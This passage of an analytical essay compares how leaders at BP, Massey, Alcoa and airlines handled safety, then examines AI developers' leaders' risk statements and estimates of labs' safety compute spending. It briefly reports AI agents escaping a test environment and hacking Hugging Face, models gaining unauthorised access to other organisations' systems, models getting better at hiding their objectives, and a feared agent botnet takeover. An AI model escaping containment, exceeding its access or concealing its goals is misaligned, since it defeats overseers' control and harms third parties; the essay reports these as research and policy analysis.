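Texas City had better indicators of this danger but did not tie bonuses to improving them. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Cost targets counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. BP dropped the completion of process-safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003. The share of these tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

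According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP executives considered intervening further at the Texas City refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. OSHA was also liable to overlook the refinery's risks, because it concentrated on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection there, in 1998.

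A BP spokesman said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* that the company's own investigation had not found budget decisions to be a critical factor or an immediate cause. The Baker Panel, which was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. The rejected flare is the best evidence against BP's position because it connects a decision to save money with the equipment that released the liquid.

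Total spending at Texas City would have been a poor guide to the danger. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In a company's accounts, spending to repair failures can look the same as spending to prevent them.

### How much of this was John Browne's doing?

Browne was well known for his leadership on climate change. The Baker Panel concluded, with hindsight, that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown the same commitment to process safety. This is an informed opinion, but it can't be tested. Browne cared about some large risks and about road deaths, but that concern did not extend to refinery explosions.

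The panel's workforce survey suggests that a chief executive's influence has limits. The table shows the percentage of respondents who disagreed that refinery management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans".

| Refinery | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% |
| Whiting | 16% | 4% |
| Carson | 17% | 0% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% |
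| Toledo | 54% | 12% |

All five refineries had the same chief executive, yet operators at Toledo were more than four times as likely to disagree as those at Cherry Point. The panel found that the good safety cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP bought them. Texas City had had eight plant managers in six years. A company's habits can survive a change of owner, and a new leader's priorities may take years to reach operators or may never reach them.

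Managers were also more positive than operators at every site, so a chief executive who asked only managers about safety would have heard a more favorable account than operators would have given.

Tony Hayward replaced Browne in 2007 and promised to focus on safety "like a laser". In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top*, the explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, and BP removed Hayward a few months later. Executives from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

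### Upper Big Branch and Don Blankenship

Two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy, where Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive. Massey's official motto put safety first and production second, and the company told investors that its injury rate was better than the industry average.

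The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) concluded in its December 2011 report that worn teeth on a cutting machine had probably struck a spark and lit a small pocket of methane. Water sprays that should have put out the flame were missing or not working. The fire then reached coal dust, which exploded through the mine. Mining engineers have known for about a century that spreading crushed limestone over coal dust stops it from exploding, and Massey had not spread enough.

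MSHA also found that managers recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one, and that staff warned crews underground when inspectors arrived. An independent panel appointed by the state's governor and led by former MSHA head Davitt McAteer likewise blamed a company culture in which breaking safety rules had become normal. Massey blamed a sudden flood of natural gas that it said nobody could have prevented. Blankenship still defends this explanation and says ventilation changes MSHA demanded made the mine more dangerous. Neither investigation accepted this account.

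Blankenship's memos are unusually direct evidence of his own priorities. In October 2005 he told Massey's mine superintendents to ignore any request to do anything other than "run coal", such as building ventilation structures, because coal "pays the bills". He wrote in a second memo a week later that safety came first. Three months after the first memo, a fire at another Massey mine killed two men.

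Prosecutors showed at Blankenship's 2015 trial that he received production reports from Upper Big Branch about every half hour, and that a former MSHA official working for Massey had warned management about the number of safety violations. Blankenship had secretly recorded many of his phone calls, and the jury heard one in which he wondered whether Massey would blow itself up if MSHA were not there.

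The jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the more serious charges, which concerned false statements about Massey's safety record. He received the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors had not charged him with causing the explosion, so the verdict does not establish that the conspiracy killed the miners.

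BP's executives resemble Carla from the first section, who wrongly believed that her engineers had the danger under control. If Blankenship meant what he said on the recording, he was closer to Ben, who understood the danger and accepted it. Better measurements might have changed decisions at BP, but Massey kept mining at Upper Big Branch after MSHA inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009.

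### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Disasters give a biased picture of leadership because investigators find budget cuts and ignored warnings at companies that had accidents, but rarely examine companies that made similar cuts and had none. It therefore helps to look at a leader known for a good safety record.

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, in 1987. He surprised investors by devoting his first speech to worker safety. He set a goal of zero injuries and required the heads of business units to report each serious injury to him within a day, with a plan to prevent another. According to O'Neill, managers were to fix hazards at once without waiting for the next budget. By 2000, the year he retired as chairman, injuries that kept people off work had fallen from 1.86 to about 0.2 a year per 100 workers.

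O'Neill cannot take credit for all of Alcoa's improvement. The company's rate was already well below the national average when he arrived, so he had inherited a working safety programme. American workplaces were also becoming safer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, injuries and illnesses that kept people off work fell by 40%, from 3.0 per 100 workers in 1992 to 1.8 in 2000. If Alcoa had just matched that fall, its rate would have reached about 1.1. By this rough comparison, a little over half of Alcoa's improvement went beyond the national trend. Some of that extra improvement may be due to better machines, or to managers who would have done the same under another chief executive.

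A leader who makes injuries so important also gives managers a reason to hide them. In 1996 a Benedictine nun told Alcoa's shareholders that fumes at one of the company's Mexican plants had made workers ill. O'Neill investigated, found that local managers had not passed the information on, and dismissed the executive in charge of the business. The case suggests that the official figures missed some cases, but the dismissal also showed managers that they could lose their jobs for concealment.

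The case for O'Neill's influence is still stronger than it is for most chief executives. His emphasis on safety came as a surprise, which makes it less likely that the board chose him because Alcoa was about to improve anyway. He also changed what managers had to report and what they could be fired for, so his beliefs could plausibly have affected work in the factories. But Alcoa's famous numbers are injury rates, like those BP mistakenly relied on. Although they are good evidence that fewer people got hurt at work, they are a poor measure of the risk of a major explosion.

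### Do profitable airlines crash less?

Airline accidents are rare, but several decades provide enough of them to analyse statistically. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents in the following year. The order matters because accidents can also reduce profits by driving customers away.

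Airlines with lower margins went on to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Earlier research had found no clear relationship. The likely explanation is that airlines short of money spend less on maintenance, training or experienced staff, but Rose could not tell from the accident data which of these mattered.

Peter Madsen re-examined the question with more recent US data in *Perils and Profits* (2013). He argued that managers respond less to profit itself than to the gap between profit and their target. For example, an airline earning a 4% margin may be tempted to postpone some training or maintenance if its target is 4.2%, because the savings could close the gap. If its target is 10%, the savings would be too small to reach it.

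Madsen found that accidents and lesser incidents were more common when an airline's profits were close to its target than when they were far above or below it. If he is right, higher profits do not always make an airline safer. Neither Rose nor Madsen measured what leaders believed about risk. Their results concern financial pressure, which affects leaders whether or not they worry about accidents.

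An airline's chief executive also has less freedom to act on personal views than the head of a mine or a refinery. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the aircraft and approve the airline's maintenance programme. It also limits pilots' hours, sets training requirements, and can ground an airline that breaks its rules. A captain can refuse to take off even if the airline's managers object.

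This may explain why the link between money and safety is fairly weak in aviation. US airlines lost tens of billions of dollars in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, yet fatal crashes became rarer.

Some discretion remains, and regulators can make mistakes with it. In January 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off the coast of California, killing all 88 people on board, after a large screw that controls part of the tail failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that it had worn out for lack of grease. The airline had lengthened the time between greasings, and the FAA had approved the change.

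### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest lesson for AI developers, as Texas City suggests, is that progress on common, easily counted problems, such as rude answers, could make leaders feel safe and delay their response to a rarer, more dangerous one. A leader's bonus formula and the kinds of bad news that reach the leader may therefore reveal more than a general promise to put safety first, which both BP and Massey made.

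Much of the rest applies poorly to AI, because people in older industries knew what they were trying to prevent. Engineers understood that an overfilled tower could release a cloud of vapour and that limestone keeps coal dust from exploding. The safeguards against both dangers had known prices, so investigators could point to a flare that BP had declined to buy. AI researchers still disagree about which failures could lead to a catastrophe and which precautions would prevent one. If a developer cancels a safety project, outsiders often cannot tell whether the project was a vital safeguard or a poor idea.

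Older industries also have long accident records. Refinery managers can count leaks as a warning sign because they know from decades of fires that leaks come before explosions. AI developers can count strange or harmful behaviour in tests, but without a history of catastrophes they can't learn which kinds matter most. Statistical work like Rose's on airlines would be impossible for AI, because it relied on 30 years of accidents.

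The third difference is that AI has few outside inspectors with legal powers, which affects how much anyone can learn about leaders as well as how safely companies behave. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews about Texas City, and prosecutors obtained Blankenship's memos and recordings. Without those powers, the public record would be mostly BP's falling injury rates and Massey's motto. Outsiders who want to compare an AI leader's words with the company's conduct must rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish, along with leaks and lawsuits.

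Weak inspection also gives the leader of an AI developer more discretion than the head of an airline. Someone with O'Neill's priorities could use that discretion to go well beyond what the law requires. A leader who wrongly believes the danger is under control could also continue longer before anyone with authority objects.

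## What have the leaders of AI developers said about the risk?

Leaders of AI developers have been far more explicit about the risk of disaster than the heads of BP or Massey were. Several have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and a few have given a probability. Their statements are hard to compare because they differ in outcome, timeframe and audience.

### The statements they signed together

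In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg did. Two months earlier Musk, but not Zuckerberg, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

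At a summit in Seoul a year later, all six American developers and Zhipu, a Chinese developer, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Because nearly all the developers signed the same text, their individual statements are more useful for seeing how they differ.

### What the probabilities refer to

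Amodei gave the best-known figure in 2025, when he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity. That range probably comes from an October 2023 podcast, in which Amodei gave it as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through deliberate misuse. Civilisation could suffer such a catastrophe without everyone dying, so neither number is clearly a forecast of extinction.

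Musk said in March 2024 that there was some chance AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% or 20%. He added that the good outcomes outweighed the bad ones.

Two people who were not chief executives have been more exact. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, an interviewer asked its co-founder Shane Legg how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI. He answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), specified both an event and a deadline.

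| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |

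These estimates don't specify a time span. If the danger were the same every year, a 20% chance over ten years would mean about 2.2% a year, while 20% over a century would mean about 0.2%. Musk's figure is consistent with either rate, and the two would justify very different levels of safety spending today.

Other leaders have avoided numbers. Hassabis said in a 2025 interview that the probability was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "pretty high". He was still optimistic, because he expected people to cooperate more as the danger grew. His answer shows that a person's estimate of the probability of disaster depends on how well they expect other people to respond, as well as on how dangerous they think the technology is.

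### How Amodei's position changed in 2026

Amodei has written more about the risk than any other leader, and readers can follow his stated view through a single year of his essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that would test humanity. He also attacked "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

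Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the essay at length. Amodei was most worried about biology. He saw a serious risk of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", though he would bet against one happening as soon as it became widely possible. He listed AI companies as a danger because they could use their products to "brainwash" millions of users. He also described a "trap" in which AI is worth so much money that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

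By the middle of the year, Amodei wanted stricter laws. Anthropic had until then campaigned mainly for transparency, meaning that developers should publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this approach was right while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had since shown that AI posed a real threat to computer security. He proposed that outside experts test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft.

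On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that AI agents developed by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

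He had rejected a slowdown in 2023, he explained, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

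1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came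 to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The November essay also contains his clearest statement about how much control developers have over the risk. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". This can be consistent with his 25% estimate. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if the industry is careful and 45% if it races, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then 25%, but the industry could lower it to 5% by being careful.

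Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The claim does need support, because Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had written in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. If Hubinger is right, Amodei may be overconfident about controlling AI, even though he is among the leaders most worried about it.

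His description of the worst outcomes changed little over the year, but he came to think they were closer and asked for stronger measures against them.

### OpenAI and SpaceXAI

Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September essay within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised outside evaluators the same access Amodei had offered. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

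Altman has long worried about the risk, but his preferred remedy has changed several times. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In January 2023 he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and that May he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

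In September 2026, Altman said slowing down would have a drawback but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A leader who cared only about the company's reputation could give the same reason.

OpenAI's board now includes Paul Christiano, who is more pessimistic. He once led alignment work at the company, and he joined the board and its safety committee the same week Amodei's essay came out. Axios quotes him as expecting that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could die as a result. His warning is conditional, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks that outcome is.

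Musk has been consistent for longer than anyone else on the list. He compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he started xAI. Since then, he has said both that the danger is high and that the risk is worth taking. If he means both, he resembles Ben in the first section, whose problem was his tolerance for risk, not his estimate of it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

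Hassabis said of Amodei's September proposal that the "direction is correct" although the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A month later he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, down from his estimate of three to five earlier in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In the same interview he argued that laws written before anyone understands the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. The Chinese news site The Paper reported these remarks in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

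*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), another Chinese account of the interview, adds that Hassabis wants people to stop thinking of AI as either destroying the world or creating a utopia, and expects that curing serious diseases will calm their fears. Hassabis and Amodei agree that powerful AI is near and that developers should take more care, but they disagree about whether governments know enough to make developers do so.

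Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the Financial Times in September that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and that Amodei's idea of slower releases was worth considering. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reports his remarks, along with an article in which DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning people can follow. Their concern may be sincere and well founded, but they work for a competitor of OpenAI.

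Zuckerberg has said the least about catastrophe. In a Facebook broadcast in 2017, he called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", without saying how serious they might be, and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

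At Microsoft, the clearest statements about the risk came from Mustafa Suleyman while he ran Microsoft AI. In December 2025 he said the company would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". He did not name a test for identifying such a system, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Microsoft had broken the promise.

### The Chinese developers

The heads of the leading Chinese developers have said little in public about extinction or loss of control. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented superintelligence as a goal for the company.

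Chinese executives have made so few statements about the risk that their beliefs about it are unknown. Their silence does not show that they are unconcerned, because they face a different government, different investors and a public that is less anxious about AI. Most of them also compete by giving models away, which is harder to defend after calling the models dangerous.

### What Anthropic tells different audiences

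In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern, Nolan reports. Anthropic also warned that autonomous models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

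Although the section is long, Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk, so its length doesn't show that Anthropic gave extinction much weight. The mentions are all in the passive voice and don't name anyone who holds the belief. Hubinger, by contrast, had written seven weeks earlier that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc explains that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate rather than fake, and thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was doing its best.

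On one point, Anthropic was more pessimistic in its prospectus than Amodei was in his November essay. It told investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also said that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. In the essay, published a month later, Amodei said that good choices could make the risks very small. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

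These statements do not flatly contradict one another, because a risk can be controllable in principle while the means of controlling it are getting worse. But each audience heard the part most useful to Anthropic. Investors who read about a danger before buying will find it harder to sue over it later, and lawmakers are more likely to pass a safety law if they believe safety is achievable. Lawfare quotes the company's own general explanation, that building a potentially dangerous technology is "a calculated bet" because someone less careful would otherwise build it.

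### Why a stated view is weak evidence

A leader's warning is stronger evidence of private worry when fewer unworried leaders would give the same warning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leader is privately worried, and that 90% of worried leaders would issue a warning. If 60% of unworried leaders would also issue it, hearing the warning raises the chance that this leader is worried from 50% to 60%. If only 10% of unworried leaders would issue it, the chance rises to 90%.

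Leaders who are not worried about the risk still have several reasons to sound worried. One is that a warning can attract researchers who care about safety. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps a company hire.

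Large developers also have a lobbying motive to warn about risk, because safety rules usually cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. Legal exposure can encourage or discourage warnings. Securities law encourages a company to list every serious danger in a prospectus, but a lawyer for accident victims could use a chief executive's frank essay to show that the executive knew about the danger in advance.

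### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics argue that talk of extinction sells AI by making it seem very powerful. Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Berkowitz reported that after the September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop openly available models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Quartz had already described the January essay as "a positioning statement".

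The timing of the September essay partly supports the critics. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and a company losing ground has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. But Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in those three months, so it was hardly desperate. A leading company could also gain from a slowdown, by preserving its lead. Since a company could have a selfish motive whether it is ahead or behind, finding one proves very little.

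The opposing argument is that the warnings work against the companies' interests, and people rarely harm their own interests to say things they do not believe. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, which would destroy much of what investors hope to buy from these companies. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including any made by Anthropic. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors. Her requests therefore support both sides of the dispute.

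The State of AI, a small news site, argues that for five years talking about existential risk had almost no downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from other developers. The site expected this to change once officers and directors had to sign a filing. The argument has some merit, because false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But omitting a danger can too, so even a lawyer who doubted the risk would probably have included the warning.

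Statements that brought the speaker little benefit are better evidence of what the speaker believes. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Willison quotes the reporter Kevin Roose, who visited the company in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme" in his conversations there. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer Saanya Ojha also rejects the charge of self-interest, but does so because Amodei argues carefully, which a good marketer could imitate.

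Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is the hardest to explain as marketing. A dangerous product might impress customers, but few would be reassured to learn that its maker does not know how to control the next one. Coxon made the largest visible sacrifice by leaving the industry altogether. Together, this evidence makes it likely that many people at Anthropic, including Amodei, believe the danger is real. It is much weaker evidence of how much profit Amodei would give up to reduce that danger, and it is no evidence about leaders at other companies.

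### A way to code the statements

To compare what leaders say with what their companies do, a researcher needs a way to score statements that two people could apply consistently. Four scores, each from 0 to 2, are enough for so few companies.

- **Probability:** 0 if the leader dismisses the risk, 1 if the leader calls it real without indicating that it is large, and 2 for an estimate of 10% or more or words such as "pretty high".
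- **Severity:** 0 for harms such as job losses, 1 for disasters that kill many people, and 2 for extinction or the collapse of civilisation.
- **Consistency:** 0 if the leader contradicts himself or herself before different audiences within a year, 1 if only the emphasis changes, and 2 if the message stays the same.
- **Cost to the speaker:** 0 if the statement costs little or helps the speaker, 1 if it includes a promise that outsiders could check, and 2 if the speaker clearly loses by it, as Coxon did.

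The table applies the scheme to each leader's most recent clear statements. A dash means that there is too little to judge.

| Leader | Probability | Severity | Consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Altman (OpenAI) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Musk (SpaceXAI) | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pichai (Google) | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
| Suleyman (Microsoft, 2025) | 1 | 2 | – | 0 |
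| Zuckerberg (Meta) | 1 | – | – | 0 |

Adding the four scores would be a mistake, because probability and severity describe how worried a leader claims to be, while consistency and cost indicate how credible the claim is. Musk and Amodei have the same probability and severity scores, but Amodei has made a promise that outsiders can check.

Scorers should also ignore what each company has spent on safety and which models it has held back. Otherwise they would give a leader a higher score for sincerity because the company behaves cautiously, and the scores would then seem to predict the same caution they were based on.

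## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

No frontier AI developer publishes a yearly safety budget. Company accounts sort costs by what the company bought, such as chips and salaries, but the same chip can run a safety experiment one day and train a new product the next. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It separates computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else, but does not show how much was spent on safety.

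Outsiders have to use substitutes for figures on safety spending. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a percentage of computing power for safety, a columnist has estimated the number of safety staff, and a blogger has counted publications. Two groups of experts have also graded what the companies promise and do. None of these measures includes the cost of delays, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026.

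### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Computing power, or compute, made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its compute. From 13 to 20 July, safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

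Anthropic considers this a conservative figure. It excludes work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, as well as the compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. The share of compute also probably understates the share of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team could question a model for months, looking for signs of deception, and use less compute than a large training run uses in a day.

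A single week can also be misleading. Suppose safety research uses 10 of the 100 units of compute a company spends on research each week, a 10% share. If the company then starts a training run that needs another 67 units a week, the share drops to 6%, even though safety research still uses 10 units. Anthropic picked the week and did the calculation itself. It describes its measurements as prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

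Safety work used about 12% of the compute in research that AI itself carried out, compared with 6% of all research compute. If both figures are right, this AI-driven research used at most half of all research compute, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4%. Safety seems to get a larger share of compute in research by Anthropic's agents than in the company's other research, perhaps because the largest training runs count as other research.

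### What 6% is worth in dollars

If a developer spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter and half of it goes to research and development, 6% of that half is $300 million. A quarterly total of $10 billion is realistic for Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the quarter that includes the week Anthropic measured.

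The one-half share for research is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took about 60%. At that share, 6% comes to $360 million. The 2025 figures rely on press reports about Anthropic's finances, and Epoch AI calls its estimates "somewhat speculative".

Research has probably taken a smaller share of compute spending since then. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 55 cents, based on the $8.945 billion in expenses and $16.286 billion in revenue reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. A company growing that fast has to use more of its chips to serve customers. If serving them cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, research would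 have taken about 45% of compute spending, and 6% of that research spending would be about $270 million a quarter. The assumed half is therefore a fair guess, and $270 million to $360 million a quarter is a reasonable range if the July week was typical.

A year of spending at that quarterly rate would cost roughly 1% of the $131 billion in cash in Anthropic's filing. The company could afford much more safety compute, but chips may be scarcer than money, and chips that a safety team is using can't also serve customers or train the next model.

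The share of spending that goes to safety is a better indicator of a leader's priorities than the dollar amount, which is a better measure of how much safety work gets done. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 as $16.3 billion and Anthropic's as $6.8 billion. If both had devoted the same percentage of that spending to safety, OpenAI would have spent more than twice as much on it. Because Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, its safety spending could also quadruple without any change in priorities.

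### OpenAI's estimate of 20%

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20%, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not comparable measures of safety spending. Anthropic's figure covers safety research but excludes classifiers, while OpenAI's covers monitoring but excludes safety research.

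The two percentages are also shares of different things. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research, and monitoring adds 20% to the compute it covers. If the developer monitors only the riskiest 10 units, monitoring adds 2 units, which is about 2% of the new total. Monitoring 50 units adds 10, or 9% of the total, and monitoring all 100 adds 20, or 17%.

OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so it bears the cost itself. But this also suggests that some of the monitoring happens while OpenAI serves customers, and Anthropic's figure for research would not include that kind of spending.

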